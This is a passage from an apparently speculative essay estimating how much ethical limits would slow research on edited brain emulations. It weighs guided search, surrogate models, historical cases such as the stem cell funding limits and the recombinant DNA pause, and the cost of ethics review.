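For a variant whose edit had no noticeable effect, the main harm is the pause itself, because she is healthy and could enjoy the life she misses. She therefore has a stronger claim to hardware than the variant in distress. If only one failed variant in ten were well enough to go on living, and the program stored the rest, it could run the healthy ones at a hundredth of ordinary speed with the same computing power it would need to run every failed variant at a thousandth.

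### Whether restoring a variant helps her

Loading the snapshot from before the edit does nothing for a variant who has lived for a subjective month since then. The restored person is only the variant's copy-sibling, whom the program could already start as often as it liked, and the variant is still either stored on a disk or gone. Loading the snapshot may count as a cure when much less time has passed, just as we would say that a doctor had cured a patient if the treatment erased an hour of delirium caused by a drug.

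A better treatment would be to reverse only the edit. If the edit made one type of receptor more sensitive, the staff could reset the receptors, and she would keep her memory of the month. This might fail if her synapses had adapted to the change, just as a patient can become ill after suddenly stopping a drug. The staff would have to run her for a while to find out.

Successful treatment would increase the program's upkeep, because each recovered variant would be a healthy person with a claim to go on living. If treatment worked for all 999 failed variants in a round, the program could no longer save hardware by storing most of them, and the limits in the table would apply in full.

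## How far guided search can replace brute force

Guided search uses theory, models or earlier results to pick promising edits before anyone runs an emulation. If it works well, the program has few failed variants to store or support. The program also loses less from a cap of ten variants a round, because ten well-chosen edits may be enough. In other fields, the measured savings in trials are often large. But an unrestricted program can use the same methods, so saving many trials does not always close much of the speed gap.

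### Ways to avoid bad trials

The most promising method is probably a surrogate, a model that predicts an edit's effects and is unlikely to have experiences. It might be a neural network trained on the results of earlier edits. If running it takes a millionth as much computation as running an emulation, the staff can screen a million edits with the computation needed for one trial, then test only those that look best.

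The staff could also emulate only part of a brain. Emulating a few cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, might show that a change to how synapses strengthen causes seizure-like activity. But it could not show whether a person with that change would remember more or still care about the same things.

Emulations of simple animals would allow tests on a complete brain. *The embodied brain* (2026), which covers simulated animals with bodies as well as nervous systems, points out that researchers can disturb these models in any way they like, whereas most techniques for disturbing living brains are too local or too broad. An edit that helps emulated flies and then emulated mice is more likely to help an emulated human, although nobody knows how often such results would transfer to humans. Sandberg's principle of analogy would protect the emulated mice too,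 so this method mostly moves the risk from people to animals.

Small, reversible edits are easier to predict than large ones. If an ability depends smoothly on some setting in the brain, and that setting is not already at its best value, a small change in one direction will help slightly and the opposite change will do slight harm. Half of all such changes would therefore be useful, a far higher share than Shulman expects. However, halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of copies needed to detect it. Small steps would also miss any pair of edits that do harm separately but help together.

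Stopping a test early spares a failing variant the rest of it. Software that searches for better computer programs already does this. In *EvoAlloc* (2026), an AI agent decides whether each candidate program gets a full test, a partial one or none. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) estimate in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that testing every candidate briefly and retesting only the top fifth uses half the resources of testing them all thoroughly.

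Early stopping helps a restrained program more if the review board caps how many variants run at once, rather than how many the program starts. In the humane round described earlier, early stopping cuts the average test from 30 subjective days to 3.9. With a cap of ten variants at once, the program could test about 77 edits in a subjective month. At a hit rate of one in 100, it would find a useful edit in about 1.9 months on average instead of 10.5.

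### Choosing each trial from the last

Toxicologists have long used a sequential design to test on fewer animals. The classical lethal-dose test gives different doses to several groups of animals to estimate the dose that kills half of them. Bruce (1985), in *An Up-and-Down Procedure for Acute Toxicity Testing*, proposed dosing one animal at a time. If it survives, the next animal gets a higher dose, and if it dies, the next gets a lower one. The doses soon cluster around the one that would kill half the animals, so few animals are given doses that are obviously too high or too low. Bruce reported a "major reduction" in the number of animals compared with the classical test.

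Dosing animals one at a time takes longer. Under OECD's *Test No. 425*, the international guideline for the procedure, laboratories usually wait 48 hours between animals, so the tenth animal would get its dose 18 days after the first. Regulators accepted the delay, and the Canadian Council on Animal Care notes that the OECD has deleted the classical test from its guidelines.

An enhancement program would face the same choice in deciding how strong to make an edit. Suppose there are 16 strengths, the weakest is known to be safe, and the staff want the strongest one a subject can tolerate. Testing the other 15 at once takes one round and could harm 15 variants. Testing one variant at a time and halving the remaining range after each result takes four rounds and harms at most four. Working upward one step at a time harms at most one, but could take 15 rounds. As a compromise, the moderate limits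 would let the staff test ten variants spread across the range, which would narrow it enough to finish in the second round.

### Savings in protein engineering

Protein engineers use directed evolution, a method much like Shulman's scheme. They alter a protein, test the variants, build on the best one and repeat. Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, added a model that learns from each round which variants to make next.

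In one study, researchers changed five positions in an enzyme to make it better at a reaction that does not occur in nature. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, giving 3.2 million combinations. They tested 216 random variants, trained a set of neural networks on the results, and tested 90 variants that the networks ranked highly. Then they retrained the networks and tested 90 more. The yield of the desired product rose from 12% to 93%, although they had tested only about 0.01% of the combinations. They estimate that ordinary directed evolution would have needed around five rounds instead of three.

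In the first guided round, nearly 30 of the 90 variants beat the best of the first 216. Another 90 random variants would have contained 0.4 that did so, on average, so the model improved the hit rate roughly 70-fold.

Guided search also produced a combination of mutations that step-by-step improvement would probably have missed. No single mutation helped much at first, and combining the most promising ones failed too. The five mutations in the successful enzyme had not stood out when tested alone. If brains behave similarly, researchers working under strict limits could use a good model to identify which harmful-looking edits are worth making together.

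The model still needed 216 blind trials to start. Yang and colleagues found that existing predictors, which rely on evolutionary history and protein stability, would have been a poor guide to an unnatural reaction. Prior knowledge helps more with natural functions. *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* describes a method that starts by using an AI model to estimate which mutants look natural. In simulations on 20 proteins, the method was 55% more likely than the best existing one to find mutants in the top 1%. Enhancing emulated minds may be more like the unnatural reaction when the aim is to improve abilities that natural selection never favoured.

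FolDE's developers also warn against always testing the variants with the highest predicted scores, because the results become too similar to improve the model much. In Yang and colleagues' second guided round, the model chose more varied mutations. The results were more uneven but included the best enzyme overall. The strict limits would rule out much of this exploration, since they forbid edits made only for what the staff might learn.

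Other protein projects report high success rates or large gains from little data. According to *Foundation models in bioinformatics*, EVOLVEpro, which also learns from small batches of tests, improved properties of six proteins by up to 100-fold. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a project by the AI company Anthropic in which 354 of 1,320 designed proteins (27%) bound their targets. At that rate, only about one in 23 rounds of ten designs would produce no protein that binds.

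A brain has vastly more settings than five positions in an enzyme, and Yang and colleagues do not know whether the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of positions or exponentially. If it grows exponentially, we can infer little from the savings in protein engineering about how many trials a brain would need.

### Savings in program search

In program search, an AI model repeatedly rewrites a computer program and an automatic test scores each version. FunSearch, an early system from Google DeepMind, used millions of samples from its language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, needs only thousands, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) then narrowly beat AlphaEvolve with just 150 samples on one problem, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum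 of their radii is as large as possible.

ShinkaEvolve needs fewer trials mainly because of how it chooses what to try next. It favours programs that score well but have few descendants, and it rejects near-copies before testing them. It shifts work toward the language models that have produced the best changes.

Gideoni and colleagues showed that these rules explain only part of the success. The instructions for the circle problem included expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners. ShinkaEvolve reached its record in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. A much simpler method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems at the same cost. It generates a batch of programs, shows the language model a random sample of those that ran, and asks for another batch.

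Changing what the programs searched for improved results more than changing the search method. On one problem, where lower scores are better, all the methods had improved the best known result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, all the methods reached 0.3482. For enhancement, this suggests that knowing which kinds of edit to consider may help more than a clever rule for choosing among them.

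ExpEvolve, a 2026 successor, looks for features that separate good programs from bad ones, such as a particular optimisation step, and then deliberately adds or removes them. On four mathematical problems, it needed between 1.7 and 26.2 times fewer tests than the simple method. Chen and colleagues also prove why features help. If K candidates have nothing in common, the number of noisy tests needed to find a good one grows in proportion to K. If the score depends in a simple additive way on d known features, it grows only in proportion to

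d log K

For a million possible edits described by 20 features, guided search needs about 280 trials instead of a million, leaving out factors that depend on noise and the accuracy required. This works only if the features are the right ones and the trials vary them separately. If every variant with more sensitive receptors also has extra connections, researchers cannot tell which change helped.

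### What a surrogate for a brain can predict

The closest thing to a surrogate for a brain is a model that predicts how neurons respond. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice watching videos. They then fitted it to new mice and tested it on images unlike any in its training. With 16 minutes of data from a new mouse, its predictions for one kind of moving pattern correlated above 0.55 with the recorded responses, after adjusting for noise. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data to do as well.

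Such a model can stand in for many experiments. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, researchers used software to screen over a million images per neuron, which would be impossible in a live animal. They list the lack of direct experimental confirmation as a limitation.

The mouse models leave out most of the information an enhancement program would need. Wang and colleagues' model covers only parts of the visual system in mice that are passively watching a screen. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, from 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice. The correlation between predicted and actual activity on individual trials was still only 0.25 to 0.37 for its largest model, without adjustment for noise. Making the model larger eventually stopped improving predictions, but adding data continued to help. The study recorded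 only spontaneous behaviour, such as running and eye movements, so the model provides no information about learning or reasoning.

A more basic problem is that an enhancement program needs to predict the effects of changing the brain, while these models predict how an unaltered brain responds to different pictures. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that models of this type do not explain how receptors, or the balance between excitation and inhibition, produce the activity they predict. The staff therefore could not simply turn up a receptor in the model to see the effect. Models that predict activity about equally well can also differ internally. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compared two models of mouse visual cortex with almost identical prediction scores. A simple decoder could read the orientation of a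 pattern from one model's internal activity 78% of the time, but from the other's only 61%.

The evidence on predicting interventions is mixed. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether circuits found inside AI models of cells could predict the effects of turning down particular genes. The predictions got the direction of the effect right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the correlation between predicted and actual effect sizes was only 0.038. A model in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) did much better. Its predictions of how electrical stimulation at different sites in two monkeys' brains would shift their visual judgements had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured shifts.

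A correlation of 0.53 could be very useful if the surrogate can screen enough edits. Suppose effects follow a bell curve and only the best one in 10,000 edits counts as useful. If the surrogate ranks ten million edits, each of the top ten has about a one in ten chance of being useful. With a correlation of 0.038, the chance is about one in 5,000. The calculation assumes that the surrogate is as accurate for extreme edits as for ordinary ones, which is optimistic if the extreme edits are unlike anything in its training data.

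Better surrogates would probably require data from altered brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that disturbing neurons shows how they respond using far less data than passive recording needs. The program could run many such experiments on partial circuits and emulated animals before it edited its first human emulation.

### When both programs use guidance

The restrained program could overtake its rival if it alone used guidance. If one edit in 10,000 is useful, a rival that tests 1,000 random variants a round needs 10.5 rounds on average to find one. A program limited to ten variants a round would match that if guidance raised its hit rate to one in 100, and would beat it with a higher rate. But a competent rival would use guidance too, so the table applies the earlier formula for the expected number of rounds to two programs with the same hit rate.

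| Hit rate | Rounds with ten variants | Rounds with 1,000 variants | Speed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 95 |
| One in 1,000 | 100 | 1.6 | 64 |
| One in 100 | 10.5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| One in ten | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Raising the hit rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 makes the restrained program ten times faster, but it also makes its rival nearly seven times faster, so the gap narrows only from about 95-fold to 64-fold. The rival then needs only 1.6 rounds per success and cannot need fewer than one, so better guidance can help it little from there. Guidance closes most of the gap once a small round usually contains a success, which for a round of ten variants happens at a hit rate of about one in 15.

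Even if one edit in ten is useful, the gap is 1.5 only if all useful edits are equally good. A round of 1,000 variants would contain about 100 useful edits, and the staff could choose the best. If the benefits of useful edits followed an exponential distribution, the average gain per round would be 6.4 times as large as with ten variants. If the staff could combine all the useful edits in each round, the average gain would be 100 times as large.

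A surrogate that ranks edits well reduces this advantage, because the rival's extra variants are less likely to be useful. In the bell-curve example above, the top ten edits each have about a 10% chance of being useful, while the top 1,000 average about 3%. The larger round would still contain nearly 30 useful edits, but it would put about 34 people at risk per useful edit, compared with ten in the smaller round.

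The unrestricted program would also get a good surrogate sooner. It could collect Yang and colleagues' 216 blind results in a single round, while a program capped at ten trials per round would need 22 rounds. Their full campaign of 396 trials took three rounds and would take the capped program 40, about 13 times as many. But the capped program could retrain its surrogate after every ten trials, so it might need fewer trials in total.

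Evidence from program search suggests that running fewer trials per round may not help much. Chen and colleagues ran 200 trials either as ten rounds of 20 or as 20 rounds of ten. On one problem, the simple method's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.66 with the smaller rounds, while ExpEvolve's barely changed. On a few other problems, the smaller rounds did better. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve reached a good result much faster with 20 parallel threads than with two, although it used more samples in total. Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods could test many programs at once, so they took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

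### Whether a surrogate could have experiences

A surrogate model accurate enough to predict how a mind would respond might itself meet Bradley and Saad's standard for moral consideration. If it did, the research program would have replaced its human subjects with subjects that also deserve moral consideration but are easier to overlook.

The risk depends partly on what the surrogate has to predict. A model can estimate one memory score without representing what the person would think or feel during the test. Predicting everything she would say over a month, including her reactions to bad news, requires reproducing far more of her psychology. If having experiences depends on how a system responds to its situation, a model that does this might have them.

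On another view, experience depends on the internal process that produces the responses. Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation then matters, because a surrogate could give the right answers through a very different process. Lima and colleagues found that models with the same accuracy can differ a great deal inside, so researchers might be able to reduce the ethical risk by choosing an accurate surrogate that is unlike a brain. But across the eight designs they compared, the more accurate models also tended to have internal activity more like that of a mouse's visual cortex, so pushing for accuracy could make surrogates more brain-like even if nobody intends it.

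Even a small probability matters when the program screens many edits. If it screens ten million and each run has a one in 10,000 chance of involving experiences like a person's, the expected number of subjects is 1,000. That is as many as in a full round of the unrestricted program, though each surrogate might run for a much shorter time.

A research program could lower the risk by using several narrow surrogates instead of one general model. One might predict seizures, another memory scores and a third sleep. None of them would need to combine perception, memory and feeling as a person does. Narrow surrogates would work less well for edits that might change a person's values or wish to go on living, because those changes may show only in how the person handles many different situations. For such edits, the program might have to choose between using a surrogate that is nearly a person and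 testing on a volunteer, who can at least be asked for consent.

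## How much ethical limits have slowed other research

Scientists in other fields have worked under ethical limits for decades, and in a few cases the delay can be measured or dated. The losses range from a few days' delay to more than half of a country's expected output in a field. Most were temporary, partly because scientists found ways around the limits. A program that had bound itself to its own rules could not work around them in this way.

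### Limits on embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal money for research on them for the first time, but only on 21 existing cell lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Scientists could still create and study new lines with non-federal money. The restriction lasted until March 2009.

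*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the effect from citations. It used 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also emerged in 1998 but faced no such limit. It compared how often American and foreign scientists cited each set. The last column of the table converts these estimates into speed gaps, assuming that a country producing half the expected research takes twice as long to make the same progress.

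| Period | US research below expected level | Implied speed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 2002–2003 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 2004–2007 | 29% | 1.4 |

If every year counts equally, American scientists did a little over four years' worth of research in seven years, a slowdown by a factor of 1.7. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically detectable.

Scientists at the top 25 American universities almost caught up after 2003, but those elsewhere did not fully catch up in the period studied. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, and it kept its embryonic research physically separate from federally funded work. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

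The policy itself can't explain most of the drop in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and projects in this field take six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists were already holding back after the 2000 election, when it was unclear what the new administration would allow. The comparison with foreign laboratories may also exaggerate the loss, because if those laboratories took up work that Americans had dropped, the gap widened by more than the American decline.

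*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted papers instead of citations and found no significant overall effect. Scientists in the United States accounted for 34% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells between 1999 and 2010, the same as their share for RNA interference. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no decline in the American contribution, though it allowed for a short delay after 2001. These results are compatible with a large early loss, which would barely change the total because only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's.

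State governments replaced some of the missing money, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. Output then rose in the states that funded the research early and fell in those that never did. The policy did more damage to the creation of new cell lines, which was its target. According to Vakili and colleagues, Moon and Cho's *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (2014) found that Americans did about 6% less of this work than their overall record in the field would suggest.

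Some countries went further and restricted the research itself. Vakili and colleagues count ten, including Germany, Japan and France. Together they produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 25% of those on RNA interference and 28% of those on other stem cells. If they would otherwise have kept their usual share, their share of the embryonic stem cell papers would have been 2.3 to 2.5 times as large. Countries with flexible rules produced more than their usual share, so the world may have lost little research overall. A restrained enhancement program is like the ten countries, because its limits apply to the work however it is funded.

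### A substitute for embryos

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University made similar cells without embryos by adding four genes to mouse skin cells. The resulting cells are now called induced pluripotent stem cells. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's separately reported doing the same with human cells.

Takahashi and Yamanaka began with 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells. No single gene worked, but all 24 together did. They then narrowed the list to four by leaving out one gene at a time.

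Ethics was part of Yamanaka's motive. He has said that he once looked at an embryo through a microscope at a friend's fertility clinic, thought of his daughters, and decided there must be another way. He was also working in one of the ten countries with restrictive rules. But the method was also medically attractive because cells made from a patient's own skin should be less likely to provoke an immune reaction. Thomson, who had no need to avoid embryonic cells, pursued it as well. Even without ethical limits, someone would probably have developed the method, though perhaps later.

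Scientists developed a substitute for human embryonic stem cells nine years after first isolating the cells themselves. If the field had refused to use embryos, the substitute might have taken longer, because the 24 genes first tested for making it came largely from research on mouse embryonic stem cells. Scientists also needed real human embryonic stem cells to judge how closely the substitute matched them. Researchers developing surrogates for emulations would likewise need real emulations for comparison.

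### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put it into bacteria, and some feared that this might create new diseases. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop some recombinant DNA experiments. According to *Trust in Science*, the letter covered only experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and those that used DNA from animal viruses.

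Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that everyone observed the pause, although many scientists disagreed with it. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California decided that the work should resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in mid-1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the most dangerous experiments needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, and some also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

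The guidelines on recombinant DNA research soon loosened. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a December 1978 revision suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some had become school exercises.

Nobody has compared this field with a similar one that did not pause, so the dates can only give bounds on the delay. Berg and Singer wrote for the conference's twentieth anniversary, 20.6 years after the letter. If the field had lost all seven months of the pause, the gap over the whole period would be 1.03. Even if biologists had achieved nothing before the guidelines loosened in December 1978, the gap would be only 1.3. This was a fixed delay of the kind described at the start, which looked serious in 1976 but made almost no difference to the total by 1995.

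Individual laboratories could still lose time while racing competitors. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health had provisionally approved but not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with an inferior carrier after the agency certified that carrier on 18 April. His university was then competing with Harvard and a small company, Genentech, to make human insulin. Genentech succeeded first, as the Institute of Medicine's *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) describes. The company had built the gene chemically, which spared it the strictest rules for handling natural human DNA.

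Useful products took longer than scientists had predicted in 1975, but Berg and Singer attribute this to unexpected difficulty in manipulating genes.

The rules loosened because millions of experiments caused no documented harm to public health. Experiments on emulations might not have such a good record. If the first edited subjects suffered, a review board would have good reason to keep or tighten its limits.

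### Spacing the first doses

In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London were given, at almost the same time, TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. All six rapidly became critically ill, but survived. If the staff had waited a few hours after the first dose, they would have known not to give the drug to the other five.

*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes the response. In 2007, European regulators issued a guideline on first trials in humans. They revised it after a volunteer died in a trial of another drug in Rennes, France, in 2016. Many trials now give each new dose to one or two "sentinel" subjects before anyone else gets it.

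Dosing one or two volunteers, called sentinels, before the rest usually adds only a short wait. In the *First-in-human study on the pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of single escalating doses* of a drug called XT1061, two people went first, and the other eight in a single-dose group followed after 72 hours if all was well. In *TRUE-1*, a Kenyan trial of a treatment for snakebite, the planned wait after a single sentinel was one to three days. A trial with six dose levels and a three-day wait at each would take 18 days longer, a small delay in a development program that lasts years. However, *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* reports that trial units disagreed about whether every dose level needs a sentinel when volunteers take repeated doses, and about how long to wait.

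If a test lasts L days and the staff start the first subject w days before the rest, the test takes 1 + w/L times as long. Suppose an enhancement program tests one edit on ten copies for a subjective month. Running one copy for three subjective days before starting the other nine would lengthen the test by 10%. Waiting for the first copy to finish its month would double it. Testing all ten in turn, as in the up-and-down toxicity test, would make it ten times as long.

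A short wait protects people only from harm that appears quickly. The volunteer in Rennes had taken the drug for several days before he fell ill. Sentinels are also less useful in a blind search where every variant carries a different edit, because the first variant's good health is little help in predicting what will happen to the second.

### Ethics review and paperwork

Nearly every clinical trial needs approval from an ethics committee. *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials* (Crosby, Malavisi and colleagues, 2023) measured start-up time in 150 cases of a hospital or clinic joining a trial, drawn from 16 trials in five countries. The median time from first contact to readiness was 234 days. Ethics approval took a median of 48 days, and a separate check on how the site would run the trial took 34. Together they made up about a third of the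 start-up time. The sample is far from ideal, since 84% of the cases were in Australia and Crosby and colleagues had to exclude 95% of their original records because of missing data.

Other studies also find long delays outside the ethics committee. *Challenges in the Implementation of the NeoOBS Study* describes a study of infections in newborns at 19 sites in 11 countries, where research approvals took 3.5 months on average and signing the contracts took 4.4 months. *Ethical and coordinative challenges in setting up a national cohort study* reports that the median wait for an ethics decision in a German study of COVID-19 patients was less than two weeks. The main cause of delay was organising the work on site, although some centres waited months for approval.

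Recent British figures suggest that governments can remove much of the delay without giving up ethics review. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Faster clinical trials bring cutting-edge treatments to patients* (2026) reports that the average time to set up a commercial trial fell from 153 days in the first three months of 2025 to 100 days a year later. pharmaphorum's *UK says it has hit target on commercial trial set-up times* says the average was once around 250 days and credits the improvement to less paperwork and standard contracts. Ethics review times hardly changed. The Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) gives a median of 29 days for commercial studies, compared with 30 the year before.

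The RECOVERY trial of treatments for COVID-19 went much faster. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022), in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, report that the investigators began drafting the plan on 9 March 2020, submitted it for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 March, and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that 11,303 patients had consented and joined by 8 June. On 16 June the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. RECOVERY took 99 days from the start of drafting to a major result, less than half the time that a typical site in Crosby and colleagues' sample needed to get ready.

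RECOVERY still had an ethics review, patient consent and an independent committee that watched for harm, so most of the usual wait must come from queues, contracts and slow organisation. But not every trial could move this fast. RECOVERY began with drugs whose risks doctors already understood. Officials also gave it priority, and the queue would return if they did that for every study.

A single review adds little time to a long project. If a trial runs for five years after its start-up, removing a 48-day ethics review would shorten the total by about 2%. Repeated reviews could slow an enhancement program more. The Health Research Authority takes a median of 19 days to approve a substantial change to an existing study, more than six times as long as the three-day round described earlier. Reviews may get faster with practice, though. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device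 trials* describes an American ethics board that reviewed one study for several institutions. The board took 11 months on the review for the first institution and about a month on each later one.

### Differences from emulation research

Scientists have never been free to experiment on thousands of people at once, so none of these limits took that freedom away. In every comparison, the less restricted side also had to obtain consent and avoid reckless experiments on people. The measured gaps, which reach about 2.5, are therefore evidence of how much review boards and narrow prohibitions slow research. They can't rule out the far larger gaps calculated earlier for a cap of ten variants a round.

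Papers and citations are also a crude measure of progress, because a count gives a breakthrough and a minor result the same weight. The 16 papers in Furman and colleagues' study each drew about 32 citations a year, or about 500 a year in total, and many of these probably came from reviews or from research on other kinds of cell. Furman and colleagues point out that their method would give misleading results if scientists had cited stem cell papers less often to avoid funders' attention.

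Experiments that nobody attempted are the hardest loss to measure. Before the 1974 letter, Berg had stopped his own recombinant DNA work after a colleague warned that it might endanger laboratory staff. Historians know about this decision because Berg later became famous. A student who avoided stem cell research in 2001 and spent her career in another field would not appear in any of these counts.

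## Turning fewer trials into calendar time

The comparison of capped and uncapped programs counted rounds and assumed that a round takes both programs equally long. Ethical limits can also lengthen each round, because the staff have to ask for consent and wait for approval. The speed gap is therefore a product:

speed gap = (ratio of rounds needed) × (ratio of round lengths)

In the mildest case, where the effects of edits follow a bell curve centred on no change, a program capped at ten variants per round needs 2.1 times as many rounds as one that tests 1,000. If the variants run at ordinary speed, each test lasts a month, and consent and review add ten days, the capped program's rounds last 40 days instead of 30. It therefore takes 2.1 × 40/30 = 2.8 times as long overall. An improvement that takes the uncapped program two years would take the capped one 5.6 years.

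### The combined estimate

The table gives the results of the same calculation for the other distributions and all three sets of limits. An asterisk marks an assumption about the program, and the four distributions are also assumptions.

| | Light | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants per round | 935* | 10 | 1 |
| Days per round | 30* | 40* | 40* |
| Gap: bell curve centred on no change | 1.0 | 2.8 | 11 |
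| Gap: bell curve, average edit harms by two standard deviations | 1.0 | 20 | not allowed |
| Gap: power-law tail, exponent 2 | 1.0 | 13 | 37 |
| Gap: one in 10,000 works | 1.1 | 127 | not allowed |

The light program runs slightly fewer variants because storing each one adds 7% to what the program spends on testing it. That is the top of the range given earlier for month-long tests. Finding a volunteer would delay the program's start, but the table doesn't include that delay.

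The strict column depends on a generous reading of the rule that an edit must be likely to benefit its subject. Under the centred bell curve, a blind edit gains the subject 0.4 standard deviations on average if the staff reverse it whenever it does harm. In the power-law case, every edit helps at least a little. In the other two cases, a blind edit will probably do harm or have no effect, so the program has to wait until the staff can use theory or a surrogate to find a better one.

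The table leaves out the computing capacity needed to support failed variants, but including it would hardly change the moderate column. A program that tests ten variants on a machine built for 1,000 has room for 990 more people. Even if all ten variants failed in every round and went on living at ordinary speed, the machine would take almost 11 years to fill up. A cap and a retirement requirement together would therefore slow research by less than the product of their separate slowdowns.

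### Review at human pace

Ten days of review lengthen a month-long test by a third, but the proportion is much larger if emulations run fast. At a thousand times ordinary speed, a test of one subjective year takes about nine hours. If a human board then needs 30 days, close to the British median for reviewing a commercial trial, the test and review together take about 83 times as long as the test alone. At ordinary speed, the same review would lengthen the same test by 8%.

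If a review takes R days, the variants run at s times ordinary speed and the test lasts L subjective days, the ratio of round lengths is

1 + Rs/L

Faster hardware therefore widens the gap, because it speeds up the unrestricted program while the restrained one still waits a month for each decision. Fifty rounds of these tests would take the unrestricted program 18 days and the restrained one more than four years. If the restrained program also needed 2.1 times as many rounds, it would take about 175 times as long as the unrestricted one.

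Slow review could also fail to protect the variants. If a variant ran at a thousand times human speed, a board that took thirty days to notice her distress would leave her in it for 82 subjective years. The program would need automatic rules for stopping a test and would have to pause the variants while the board deliberated.

While the board considered an edit to memory, the staff could test edits to attention on another subject. With 83 such lines of research in rotation, the program would complete as many tests as it would without review. No single line would advance any faster, and the combined gains would match those of a program without review only if edits from separate lines worked together in one mind. The board would also have 83 times as much to read.

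### Faster reviewers and standing approval

If the reviewers were emulations running at the same speed as the variants, 30 days of deliberation would take 43 minutes. The round would then be 8% longer instead of 83 times longer. In her talk on brain emulation, Salamon pointed out that a project four years ahead of its rivals would have four thousand years to design safety measures if its emulations ran a thousand times faster. Only reviewers who ran that fast could use the extra time, since a human board would still have four years.

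Shulman described something like this in a comment reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his scenario, earlier versions of the emulations test how learning and modification have changed the later versions' values. The tests are meant to keep the workforce true to the aims of a national project, which shows that fast reviewers may serve the operator rather than the subjects. To be independent, reviewers would need to run on hardware the laboratory doesn't control.

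The reviewers would also be emulated people with the same claims as the subjects. If they ran continuously, they would live through a thousand years for every calendar year. Pausing them between reviews would help, since 50 reviews of 30 days each add up to about four subjective years. As a compromise, fast reviewers could judge every round and a human board could audit the program every 20 rounds. The average round would then take about five times as long as in the unrestricted program.

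Standing approval can also save time. The board approves a class of edits in advance, such as changes of up to 5% in the sensitivity of one type of receptor, with fixed rules for when a test must stop. If nine in ten rounds needed no further review, the average round would take 9.2 times as long as in the unrestricted program. If 99 in 100 needed none, it would take 1.8 times as long.

Small approved changes can add up to a large one. Fifty successive increases of 5% would make a receptor more than 11 times as sensitive, even if each one was within the rules. The board would have to limit the total change from the original brain as well as the change in each round.

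Standing approval also helps least with unfamiliar edits, which may be the ones worth finding. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models people directing AI agents. In the model, better agents reduce the human effort a task requires, but a task twice as large still takes roughly twice the effort. If ethics review works the same way, better agents could shorten the review of each new kind of edit, but reviewing a hundred new kinds would still take people about a hundred times as long as reviewing one.

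### Trading copies for speed

A program limited to ten variants could use its spare hardware to run them up to a hundred times faster. The unrestricted program can also run fewer copies faster, and it often should, because small rounds can yield more improvement per variant. If speed had no limit and nothing else took time, both programs would do best to run one extremely fast variant after another, and the cap would not slow research.

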